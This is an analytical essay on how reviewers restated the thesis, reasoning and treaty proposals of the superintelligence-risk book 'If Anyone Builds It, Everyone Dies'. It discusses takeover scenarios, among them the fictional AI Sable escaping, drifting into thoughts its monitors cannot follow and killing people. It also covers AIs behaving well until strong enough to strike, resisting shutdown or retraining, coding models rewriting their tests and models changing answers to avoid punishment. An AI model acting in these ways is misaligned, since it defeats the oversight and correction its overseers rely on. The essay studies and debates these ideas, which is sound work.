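Two outlets got the title wrong, though both also printed it correctly on the same page. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares. The line under the headline calls him the co-author of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Die", but the editor's note just below has the correct title. Two weeks later, the caption under the cover photograph in KNA's review read "everybody dies", while Linß's text had "everyone". The book's German edition keeps the English title, so translation doesn't explain that mistake.

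Neither mistake changes the claim, since the thesis itself says "will die" and "everybody" means the same as "everyone". A smaller change in Publishers Weekly matters more. The magazine printed the American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, with "Will" instead of "Would". "Would" describes what such a machine would do if it existed, while "will" suggests that one is coming. The review underneath keeps the "if", so only the subtitle is misleading. The British edition avoided the problem because its subtitle is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. Robinson dropped the condition without misquoting anything, so counting misquotations would be a poor way to measure fidelity.

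### The case against the authors

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, happily recommends the book to lay readers, but he has what he calls a huge problem with how it handles its thesis. He thinks the book often states the limited claim but also frequently states or implies the unlimited one. He is sympathetic to the limited claim. The unlimited one requires at least one more premise, and he sees two ways to supply it.

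The shorter way goes like this:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. People will in fact build it in a world very like today's, because it is coming very soon or because weaker AIs won't change much before then.
3. Therefore everyone will die.

Shlegeris used to argue this himself, and believed at the time that Yudkowsky and Soares did too. He now thinks they can't mean it, because they claim neither to know when superintelligence will arrive nor that weaker AIs will be unimportant. So he attributes a longer argument to them:

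1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. But the world may be very different by then. Superintelligence could be decades away, fairly powerful AI could have been in use for a while, and researchers could have much more practice in getting AIs to do what they want.
3. Those differences won't change the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

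By Shlegeris's account, the authors are confident of the third step and write almost nothing about it or about the second. He himself doubts the third step, but his complaint about the gap would stand even if they turned out to be right. (His conclusion also takes for granted that somebody builds the machine. Without that, either argument gets only as far as the title.)

The authors' pages support his point about the wording. *March to Stop Superintelligence* gives the limited thesis near the top and says it is no exaggeration. A few paragraphs later, when explaining why a national law wouldn't be enough, it says that if anyone builds machine superintelligence, "everyone dies, everywhere", without the limit. The book says on page 74 that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". That claim goes well beyond the training methods of 2025,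 although it doesn't cover an AI designed by hand.

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, called the move a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim that is hard to defend (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Here the motte is that building superintelligence directly, by scaling up current methods without understanding them better, would kill everyone. Greenblatt took the bailey to be that everyone will die if superintelligence arrives on the current path, short of a miracle or a pause of perhaps 15 years or more. He expected people to have an enormous supply of AI labour before superintelligence arrives, which could change both the methods and how well people understand them, though not necessarily for the better.

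### The defence

Greenblatt was replying to *The title is reasonable*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Raymond Arnold (Raemon). Arnold thought that many people who said they rejected the title didn't disagree with the thesis. Some might expect researchers to learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to predict what the next model will do, and others might expect a careful company to stop before it trains anything too dangerous. Both groups expect the condition to fail, which is no objection to the claim about what would happen if it held.

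He admitted that the phrase about current techniques is slightly unclear. He took it to cover any AI that people "grow" through opaque training, when they can't predict with decent confidence how powerful the next version will be or how it will behave in unusual cases.

He partly conceded the charge of motte and bailey, granting that his phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish" and adding to his post that people may reasonably disagree about how different the methods would have to be. But he also thought the words "anything like" set a very high bar, so steady progress at present rates wouldn't make the methods different enough. Another commenter, Ben Pace, denied that the two claims were far enough apart for the label to fit. In a true motte and bailey the modest claim is a technicality, but Pace thought most people would happily approve a training run of exactly the lethal kind. Pace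 seems right about the practical stakes, but his point doesn't fill in the third step of Shlegeris's argument, which is about what happens when people have learned a great deal more.

Arnold's answer to the complaint of exaggeration is stronger. Years of consistent writing show that Yudkowsky and Soares believe their title. They write that they don't mean it as hyperbole, so Williams, who found it hyperbolic, was disagreeing with them but hadn't shown that they overstated their beliefs. Their sincerity answers the complaint of exaggeration, but someone can sincerely believe two claims and still slip from one to the other.

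Sincerity doesn't make the confidence reasonable, either. Neel Nanda, another commenter, made no accusation of bad faith but thought it unwise to defend a chance of death above 98% when a claim of more than 20% would have been far easier to support and would justify many of the same conclusions. In *The title is reasonable*, Arnold himself gives about 60% to everybody dying if anyone builds superintelligence, and 80% to a catastrophe with no recovery. He also tried out a title that more of his colleagues could have endorsed, "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", but conceded that it didn't quite work.

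### How sure, and what counts as dying

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book's title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralyzed, and nobody would include that in the warning. The page's own confidence seems to vary. It begins by calling it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but then calls extinction "the most likely outcome", which could mean anything from a bare majority to near-certainty.

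Yudkowsky had used the softer wording before the book, in a *Time* article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*. The article called the death of everyone "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under anything remotely like current circumstances. Soares (2026) returned to the softer wording in the Zeteo essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, and described the view that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction as "slightly weaker". Ten per cent is far from 98%, and a reviewer who treated them as nearly the same would deserve a correction. Yet when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking summarised the argument as AI that "might kill us", Soares answered that it was a little more than "might".

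Soares also uses "dies" broadly. In the comments on Arnold's post, he said he was happy with the title despite some chance of survival, because he thinks survival is less likely than Greenblatt does and counts more outcomes as death. If an AI kept creatures that were to humans what dogs are to wolves, or sold digital copies of people to aliens, he would tell a general audience that everyone had died. He thought mentioning the aliens would only confuse people. Greenblatt agreed that some of those cases amount to death, but expected some people to remain alive in the ordinary sense in most futures where AI takes over. He put the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at perhaps 30%, but thought a takeover would be terrible even without extinction.

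In a forum comment, Soares broadened "death" to include some of what Ord meant by "existential catastrophe", a term Ord's readers had narrowed to "extinction". A reviewer who takes "everyone dies" literally is still restating the book correctly, because its printed thesis is about everyone, everywhere on Earth, and the comment doesn't change that thesis.

### Which version is the original

The four writers in the table who dropped only the limit restated the book's title perfectly but left out a condition of its thesis. The thesis is the better standard for judging them, because a title has to be short. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its exact claim on page 7, in bold so that nobody would miss it.

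But they chose the title, and they repeat the claim without its limit in their own voice. A reviewer who does the same therefore counts as omitting the limit rather than altering the claim. Robinson's "Everyone will die" also drops the "if", so it misstates the claim both with and without the limit.

A restatement can also be too narrow. Someone who wanted the book to sound moderate might report that it warns only about a superintelligence built tomorrow with today's tools. That would change the claim in the authors' favour, because "anything remotely like" covers much more, though how much more is unclear. Greenblatt asked whether the thesis would still apply after a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a human, had spent a hundred years apiece on the problem. He thought it wouldn't, but the sentence on page 7 doesn't settle the question, so it would be unfair to mark a reviewer down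 for guessing either way.

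## How reviewers restated the reasoning and the proposals of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A reviewer can quote the book's thesis word for word and still misreport why its authors believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the thesis in four steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, so they can't write a goal into one as a programmer writes an instruction.
2. Training doesn't settle what such an AI will want. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar carries energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners without calories. Somebody who knew only the rules of natural selection wouldn't have predicted that. An AI may likewise end up with drives that suited its training and lead somewhere strange once it has more options.
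3. Most of the things an AI might want leave no room for people. They use up resources and might switch the AI off, and keeping them alive is rarely the most efficient way to get something else.
4. A superintelligence would win. People would be like the Aztecs facing guns, beaten by weapons they didn't know were possible. Nobody recovers from such a defeat, so humanity gets only one real attempt at building a safe superintelligence.

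*Book Review* (2025), from the AI newsletter Transformer, mentions both the sweeteners and the Aztecs. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who finds the authors overconfident, summarized much the same chain of reasoning, and Max Harms reprinted his summary in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms, who works at MIRI, thought Wildeford had laid out the book's points nicely, so a critic and a colleague of the authors roughly agree on what the argument is.

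Three middle chapters of the book tell a story about how AI might cause human extinction. In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which escapes and kills people with an engineered cancer.

Reviewers can dispute these steps in different ways. A reviewer who says the book lacks something printed on page 4 has made a clear error. One who says the argument depends on an unstated premise that its authors reject has made a contested claim about what the argument implies, and quoting the book isn't enough to settle it. A reviewer can also report a step correctly and honestly disagree with it.

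### Definitions

The *New York Times* wrongly complained that the book never defines "superintelligence" or "intelligence"; Adler found the definitions on pages 4 and 20. In *Here lies humanity dead by fancy*, Dave Karpf complained that the authors "can't define intelligence" and dismiss the problem. His complaint is harder to refute, because someone could read the definition on page 20 and still think it a poor one.

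The definition of superintelligence affects the fourth step, "a superintelligence would win." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, defines it as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the first definition, the fourth step needs evidence, because a machine could beat everyone at every mental task and still lack factories, laboratories and time. Under the second, it is true by definition that the machine could win, and the open question is whether an AI that merely out-thinks people would qualify. Raising that question would have been a better objection than the one the *Times* printed.

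### Malice and indifference

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he told his own readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. The review is behind a paywall, but Mowshowitz reprinted long passages with his own replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Mowshowitz recommends the book, so his interpretations of its critics should be checked against their own words.

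Marcus reduces the book's argument to three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come and will be smarter than us, any AI smarter than any human will "inevitably seek to eliminate all humans", and the only thing people can do about it is not build it. Mowshowitz objects most to the second premise. Mowshowitz says Marcus goes on to argue that existing AIs have shown no malice, whereas the book expects AI to be indifferent.

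The second premise is a better restatement than Mowshowitz allows, because it doesn't mention malice. An AI could set out to eliminate people because they might switch it off. Wildeford's summary gives this as one of the reasons and adds that it isn't "an act of malice". Sable certainly kills on purpose. The premise does leave out the limit to present methods, and it makes killing an aim when it could also be a side effect. But the rebuttal, if Mowshowitz has reported it correctly, is a plain error, because it answers a claim about hatred that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make. The good behaviour of today's AIs could still count against the second step of the argument, which is about what training produces, but not against the third.

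McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, a review for the *New Zealand Listener*, kept the book's point that the machine would be indifferent to people. In the review, people die without a war, when the machine turns the planet's organic matter into computers, boils the oceans for coolant or surrounds the sun with solar collectors. But McLauchlan misstated an earlier step, explaining the alignment problem by saying that code does exactly what programmers tell it to, and not what they want. That is close to Russell's King Midas problem, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry that training may not give the machine the stated goal at all. McLauchlan then says, correctly, that AIs "aren't programmed, they're grown", so the review treats two different explanations as one.

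The newsletter Transformer accepted that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to people, but asked why that should be fatal. It argued that humans dominate monkeys and could use the space, yet monkeys are still here. One reader replied that people have endangered more than half of primate species in pursuit of timber and farmland. Transformer's complaint is honest disagreement, because it says the book doesn't *satisfactorily* explain why alien goals would mean extermination. Ball had wrongly said in *The Spectator* that the book skips the explanation.

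### A story with many steps

Marcus also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a statistical mistake. In their scenarios, AIs decide to build biological weapons, blackmail everybody in their way, succeed at the blackmail and escape detection throughout. When you string enough unlikely events together, he says, "you wind up with really long odds".

The arithmetic is right for any single story. If a plan has five steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. But the authors don't claim that events will follow their story. Just after it they write that "there are many different ways the future could go", and that all of them end in the same place. If an AI had 20 independent plans, each with that 3% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be

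1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

With 100 plans it would be 96%. So Mowshowitz is right that treating the story as the argument is a plain error. He points out that Sable, the AI in the story, keeps backup plans and expects some of its moves to fail.

Marcus could defend part of the objection by arguing that the plans are not independent. If every plan requires the AI to make new biology work without years of experiments, and there is a 50% chance that this is impossible, then no number of plans can raise the AI's overall chance of success above 50%. A failed attempt might also warn people, and Marcus expects that they would then fight back. Mowshowitz doubts that they would unite in time.

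The argument's four steps are a better target for criticism, because all of them have to hold. Somebody who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 41% for the whole argument. To reach the 98% that Mowshowitz attributes to Yudkowsky, the steps have to average 99.5% each. The blogger Nostream argued similarly that one good doubt about any step is enough to lower the risk a lot, and put it at 10% to 20%. Mowshowitz replied that people aren't safe just because one step in one argument fails, since there may be other routes to the same outcome. That is fair, though the book would then need to support those other routes as well.

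### Collier and Harms on sudden jumps

Collier claims that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. Whether the book implies this is disputed, and Collier's exchange with Harms shows that the dispute depended heavily on wording. The review changed after publication. In the original, which Harms quotes, Collier described an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs get better at improving AIs until one of them exceeds all of humanity. Collier called this idea "load-bearing for everything that follows" and said the authors had barely explained it. Collier also attributed to them the unstated premise that today's AIs are so unlike whatever comes out of the explosion that "any work we do now is irrelevant".

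Harms checked Wildeford's summary for any point that required an intelligence explosion. He argued that even if progress took decades, AIs would still be grown, their goals would still be alien, and power would still be useful to them. He added that the authors had deliberately written a story without an intelligence explosion, in which the AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until it already controls the planet.

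Collier disputed the claim that people would get only one attempt, writing that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms replied by comparing the situation to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one mission. People have spacecraft and a good deal of relevant experience, but they still get only one try, because a miss kills everyone. He thought work on today's AIs is likewise useful but *insufficient*, because failing to control a weak AI teaches people something but doesn't give them experience with an AI that can take over the world.

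Collier replied in the comments and conceded part of the criticism. After several drafts that tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, Collier had chosen the most extreme version, "which I now agree is not accurate". Collier still defends the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first truly general AI differs radically from the systems before it, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to believe that their story avoids such a break.

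The evidence for this was Sable. Galvanic leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and the book says "a new sort of mind begins to think". In Collier's account, one technical breakthrough leads Sable to realise for the first time that it wants new skills and can change itself to get them. The same breakthrough leads it to find a plan to escape and develop a private language of thought.

Another commenter suspected that every sentence of this summary was false, and cited passages from the book as evidence. The book says Sable's thoughts are "not really" unprecedented, because AIs in 2024 had already been thinking about how to avoid retraining. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had built the system to reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The story involves three technical advances, not one.

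Collier accepted part of the correction about the language, but pointed to page 123, where Sable's thoughts drift into concepts that the company's monitoring tools can't follow, as if a person had stopped thinking about thunder gods and started thinking about electricity. A third commenter thought the correction counted against Collier but changed little, since the corrected version still has a sudden gain in ability that breaks the safeguards. The commenter who had objected also granted that Sable's success in steering its own training was in some sense a discontinuity. The summary therefore contained clear errors, but they didn't undermine the point it was meant to support.

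The story describes companies that keep developing AI until one system's "deep capabilities" beat the "shallow tricks" that contain it. Collier took this to mean that no safeguard will hold beyond some level of intelligence, and called that a discontinuity. The commenter agreed that there is such a level and said the book argues for it at length.

However, AI could cross a dangerous threshold through gradual progress, without a sudden jump in ability. The important question is whether people could learn from earlier AIs how a dangerous one would fail. Harms suggests a reason why they might not. An AI too weak to take over has no reason to try, so it may behave well until it is strong enough. If so, smooth progress in ability could still produce an abrupt change in behaviour, and the argument doesn't need Collier's discontinuity. But Harms says only that this might happen. He says it is hard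 to tell whether the first dangerous AI will resemble current ones, and describes himself as more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

Collier reasonably replies that a title saying there's an unacceptably high chance we all die would have been fine. Collier objects to the certainty, and can't see how anyone could be certain if weaker AIs might teach us enough to handle stronger ones. Collier also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could conquer the world, because the biologists Collier consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do the bioengineering involved without long rounds of experiment. Much of the quarrel over discontinuity is therefore an honest disagreement about how sure to be.

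Collier's published review now uses "fast takeoff" instead of "intelligence explosion", reports Yudkowsky's denial, and no longer says that everything depends on the idea. Reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback, and here it made the restatement more accurate. The review still makes two claims that the book contradicts. Collier writes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe studying present systems "can teach us anything at all", but they draw on such systems throughout the book and, as Harms notes, call the researchers who study AIs' inner workings "heroes". Collier also attributes their chip policy to a belief that the danger will come from a single AI, but the book says "it doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough".

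The book's defenders also made mistakes. Jeffrey Ladish, whose response Mowshowitz reprints, told Collier that the review failed the authors' ideological Turing test. In the same round-up, Mowshowitz says that the book "very explicitly" doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A few paragraphs later he excuses the book for not discussing one by saying that it argues about what happens if an explosion occurs. The book actually argues about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, by whatever route.

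Kelsey Piper's review in The Argument clearly separates three premises that the authors state from two that she says they leave implicit. Readers can check the first three against the book and judge the other two for themselves.

### MacAskill, and a misreading in the other direction

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, read the book much as Collier did. According to Mowshowitz, MacAskill's short review treats the argument as relying on a sudden jump in AI ability. Mowshowitz replies that the example story includes a mild jump, but the argument doesn't depend on one. MacAskill also objected to the comparison with evolution, because AI developers can test a system in many environments and train away what they dislike. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison alone, but the comparison is only the first of several premises in the book. Later premises include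 the claim that some flaws stay hidden until an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered MacAskill in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), complaining that critics keep turning "insufficient" into "irrelevant". MacAskill accepted the distinction but asked how anyone can be confident that current work will stay insufficient, even with the help of fairly capable AIs, and that only a global halt makes a difference. Collier had also raised the question of confidence. MacAskill himself has put the risk at between 1% and 10%.

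MacAskill wanted to show what he was disagreeing with, and had GPT-5 Pro summarise the book from a PDF to keep his own biases out. According to the summary, building a superhuman AI would be "predictably fatal for humanity", and the book proposes a treaty to monitor computing power, a ban on research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, action against rogue data centres. The summary keeps the conclusion, the condition that someone builds such an AI, and the remedy, but omits the limit to present methods and all four steps of the reasoning. MacAskill then asked the model what readers would *think* the book was about. It described a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto whose authors want governments ready to bomb, but this is a model's guess and not evidence of what any reader thought.

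In defending the book against misreadings, Bensinger had restated a few paragraphs by MacAskill, a fellow specialist, as more or less calling on governments to "sit back and let it happen". MacAskill denied holding this view and several others that Bensinger had attributed to him, though he admitted that his sentence on the control of computing power was badly worded. Shlegeris called the restatement a ridiculous straw man and asked some AI models about it, whose answers also described it as unfair. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but still thought that most people who read the review would have drawn similar conclusions.

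### Whether an AI would want anything

The second step is that training leaves an AI with wants of its own, and several reviewers objected to the word "wants". McLauchlan's review reports this step and then honestly disagrees with it, objecting that today's models are "statistical tools with no agency" and that it isn't obvious they will develop grandiose goals when they reach some level of ability.

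A *Washington Post* review, reprinted in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, went further, saying the authors imply that AI may already have gained "some form of sentience" and learned to hide it. Their argument doesn't need sentience. A chess program steers towards checkmate whether or not it feels anything, and a superintelligence that steered the world in the same way would be just as dangerous without feelings. But the authors write of AIs "thinking thoughts" about how to avoid retraining, which a reader could easily take as a claim about inner life, so whether they imply sentience is open to argument.

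Defenders of the book say that AI systems come to want things as they become competent. In their view, a system that learns to keep trying different approaches to a problem until one succeeds will treat a safeguard as one more obstacle. Under Harms's essay, one commenter gave the example of coding models that rewrote the tests they were supposed to pass. Collier answered that companies could fix such behaviour with some effort and hadn't made it a priority.

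One reviewer changed position after seeing new evidence. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, had said the book never shows that a capable AI must want things. A 2026 update described an experiment in which models made positive judgements about 74% of the time. The rate fell to 3% in other runs, where the models had no memory of that exercise and were told that positive judgements would bring "punishment". The reviewer concluded that these models steer by the consequences they expect, which is "not yet a goal" but a gesture towards one. This gives some support to the second step, but it doesn't show that an AI's wants would be alien, since avoiding punishment is a very familiar motive.

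### The treaty

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They also want to outlaw publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques. Treaties would apply these rules everywhere, backed by military force.

The draft on their website fills in the details, with the warning that its authors aren't policymakers and that its numbers are guesses. A new agency would supervise AI much as the International Atomic Energy Agency supervises nuclear material. The rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a system:

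| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports it in advance, and the agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The draft limits unmonitored chips to sixteen Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000), twice the number that the book calls clearly safe. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, sixteen would take a week to reach the reporting level and two years to reach the ban. A company with 20,000 would reach the ban in about 14 hours, and Collier notes that the leading companies train on tens of thousands. The proposal would therefore hardly affect a university laboratory but would stop the leading companies almost at once. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later version gives the same thresholds.

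Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies, the member must first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members may also take them against countries that never signed. The other members promise not to treat such a strike as an act of aggression.

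### Five versions of the remedy

Reviewers were not obliged to read the online draft, so this section marks each reviewer's version against the proposals in the book itself.

| Version | Limits on chips | Limits on research | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| GPT-5 Pro, for MacAskill | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Collier | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |
| McLauchlan | Altered | Kept | Kept |
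| Ball | Omitted | Altered | Altered |

Transformer restated all three points in three sentences. Its review then objected that the book had described its policy in the most shocking way possible. Force stands behind every international agreement, the review argued, and most people don't dwell on the bombing.

Collier correctly reports that the rule is about owning chips *without monitoring*, which a hasty reader could mistake for a ban on owning them at all. Collier adds that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies would "tank the global economy". Harms asks how they would do so, since eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, few people keep them at home, and everyone could go on using existing AI. He concedes that Nvidia's share price would fall. The two disagree here about economics, and neither has misread the proposal.

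Ball's version is the least accurate. Ball wrote in *The Spectator* that nuclear powers would track "all AI research" and strike any country that engaged in it, but the book proposes striking rogue data centres and stopping research that leads towards superintelligence. *Reason* widened the scope in the same way. Ball's main objection, that the plan could start a nuclear war, still applies to what the book proposes. The review mocks the idea that China would sit quietly while the United States attacked North Korea. Article XII does ask governments to accept one another's strikes calmly, and it is reasonable to question whether they would.

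Ball supposes that Yudkowsky and Soares ran the risk of nuclear exchange "possibly unintentionally", but Yudkowsky had openly accepted that risk in his 2023 *Time* article. The forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes him as wanting allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

McLauchlan writes in the *Listener* that Yudkowsky defended air strikes on rogue data centres "in a recent New York Times op-ed". This is almost certainly a mistake for Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which contains the well-known passage on such strikes and was more than two years old by then. The same article may also be the source of the review's other mistake. McLauchlan writes that Yudkowsky wants large chip clusters closed, as he demanded in *Time*, but the book proposes supervising them.

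In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris calls the first two parts the best available introduction to the risk for a general audience but recommends skipping the last, which contains the proposals. MacAskill worried that people misunderstand the term "AI safety". He had tried and failed to persuade someone rich enough to double the world's charitable spending on AI safety to start funding it. The potential donor took the term to mean "stop AI development" and thought that was a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the *Time* article had a lot to do with this misunderstanding.

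## What readers outside the field said the books claim

Most of the restatements so far came from people who review books professionally or who already argue about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for other readers, whom Collier described as the "sane and happy majority" who have never read through the disputes about AI safety. Some of these readers wrote down what they thought the book claimed, as did some readers of the three older books.

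### Nine readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Huntington (2026), a physician in South Dakota, reviewed the book for the medical journal *Family Medicine*. A social scientist with a background in national security, who hadn't thought much about AI risk, posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* on LessWrong. The technical writer Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, recommended the book but wasn't convinced. A blogger called cipher was persuaded partway through. Brad Lyerla and a prolific reviewer called Manny reviewed it on Goodreads. The other three reviewers are Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, the environmental writer Williams, and Linß of the news agency KNA. Linß is a professional journalist and Manny had already read several books on superintelligence, so neither is a typical lay reader.

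People chose to write these pieces, and web searches found them, so they show what kinds of mistakes lay readers make but not how common each kind is.

The marks cover the five parts of a claim. To keep the conditions, a reader had to report both the "if" and the limit to methods and understanding like today's. Keeping the reasons required explaining why a superintelligence would want something its makers didn't intend, and why that would kill people. Keeping the remedy required reporting that governments would act together to stop work on superintelligence.

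| Reader | Date | Conclusion | Conditions | Confidence | Reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Unwrapped | Autumn 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |
| Social scientist | Autumn 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Altered |
| cipher | Autumn 2025 | Kept | Omitted | Altered | Altered | Omitted |
| Lyerla | October 2025 | Kept | Altered | Kept | Kept | Altered |
| Johnson | January 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Omitted |
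| Manny | February 2026 | Kept | Omitted | Altered | Altered | Omitted |
| Huntington | July 2026 | Kept | Omitted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Linß | September 2026 | Kept | Omitted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Williams | November 2026 | Kept | Omitted | Kept | Altered | Omitted |

All nine readers reported the book's claim that everyone dies, which is on its cover. Only three kept both conditions. Ethics Unwrapped and Johnson quoted the sentence from page 7, and the social scientist paraphrased, tracing the danger to the way companies train large language models.

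Johnson's good marks need a caveat, because he says that some of his content is AI-assisted and he explains the book's core argument by quoting Scott Alexander's review. In Alexander's version, "maybe" AI will be smarter than humans at some point, and "maybe" it will eventually replace us. Yudkowsky and Soares pride themselves on avoiding that word, in a line that Williams quotes with irritation. Johnson's review does convey their certainty, because he quotes their thesis in full earlier, but a reader who skipped to the explanation of the core argument would think Yudkowsky and Soares were less certain than they are.

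Readers restated the book's remedy least faithfully. Five of the nine left it out, and the two who altered it both changed what the authors want people to stop. The social scientist described a treaty to ban "AI development", but the authors want to ban only the work that leads towards superintelligence. *Reason* and *The Spectator* made the same mistake, as did other Goodreads members. Alvin, who has worked in AI for three decades and so isn't a lay reader, complained on Goodreads that the book tells the world to stop all AI research. In a review on an earlier copy of the Goodreads page, Nirav Savaliya gave the book one star for asking policymakers to bomb AI labs, though its targets are rogue data centres.

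Lyerla wrote that people are in a race to solve alignment before someone "grows" a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want the opposite, a ban under which everyone stops racing. Lyerla also defines a superintelligence as an AI that "thinks for itself" and expects one "any year now", a forecast that Yudkowsky and Soares decline to make.

That definition matters because the book's own definition is about ability. Like the *New York Times* reviewer, cipher complained that the authors never clearly define superintelligence. Yet Faith, a Goodreads member who said much of the book was over her head, opened a review two days after publication by quoting the book's definition.

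### The reason to stay switched on

The social scientist gave the fullest account of the reasoning, which begins with training that gives an AI strange wants and ends when it is too late to stop the machine. In this account, a superhuman AI might kill people deliberately, as ranchers shoot wolves that eat their cattle, or accidentally, as suburban developers destroy the wolves' habitat without thinking about wolves. Nobody can tell when such a system is close, so somebody will probably build one while trying to get rich.

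The social scientist couldn't find any argument for why the AI would want to survive. If training can leave it indifferent to human survival, the social scientist asked, why wouldn't it be indifferent to its own? Perhaps it would want "the silicon equivalent of nirvana" and leave everybody alone. The reader cipher raised the same objection, calling the AI's wish to stay switched on an unstated assumption and a major flaw.

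Russell's coffee machine example shows how a machine could resist being switched off without valuing its own existence. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this in a passage that the social scientist quotes. They write that an AI with many preferences probably has at least one that it could satisfy a little better with one more gram of matter. A machine that is off can't satisfy any of them. Five of the six reviewers of *Human Compatible* omitted this step, and two readers here went back to look for it and didn't find it, which suggests the authors should have spelled it out.

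The social scientist's other objections don't depend on a missed step. One is about trade-offs. The social scientist is vastly more intelligent than the mosquitoes in the back yard, is hostile to them, and knows of pesticides that would kill them, but doesn't spray because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. The authors say that a single preference with no upper limit is enough to make an AI use up everything. The social scientist replies that people have such preferences too, and that conflict between their goals restrains them.

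This is a good reply, but it only helps if harming people would also harm something the AI values. The mosquitoes survive because their neighbour happens to like butterflies. An AI could weigh a hundred conflicting goals and still have no reason to treat human deaths as bad.

The reviewer, a social scientist, also doubts that an AI would go straight from being too weak to attack to being certain to win, with no period in between when it might win or lose. Harms had suggested that a weak AI would behave well until it was strong enough. The reviewer answers that an AI that wants to protect its present goals can't afford to wait, because its makers may retrain it first. It would have to strike early, when its chances are poor, and people would get a warning, though the reviewer admits they might ignore it.

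The social scientist's review is scathing about the book's treatment of international cooperation, the one subject in it that the reviewer knows well. The reviewer compares the proposed treaty to asking a homeowners' association to condemn a drug war on its street. According to the reviewer, the book keeps comparing AI to nuclear weapons but never mentions the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for a UN agency to supervise all nuclear projects, which failed in better circumstances than today's.

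cipher agreed with the book in the end, but not with quite the claim it makes. The first half of cipher's review, written at page 49 of 233, attacked its "simplistic arguments". The second half begins in the same spirit. On page 51 the authors describe an OpenAI model that hacked its way around an obstacle and "behaved as if it wanted to succeed". cipher insisted that they meant it really wanted to, and then quoted their statement that such tenacity is best thought of as a property of "moves that win", not of a mind.

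After finishing the book, cipher decided that the authors must be talking about the industry's push to build autonomous agents, which are designed to act with a purpose. That is closer, but the book's claim on page 52 is broader. If engineers keep demanding better performance on harder problems, training makes an AI more and more like something that plans, whether or not anybody set out to build an agent. The book finally persuaded cipher that superintelligence "poses an existential threat", which is weaker than the authors' thesis that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

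### Greed, efficiency and paperclips

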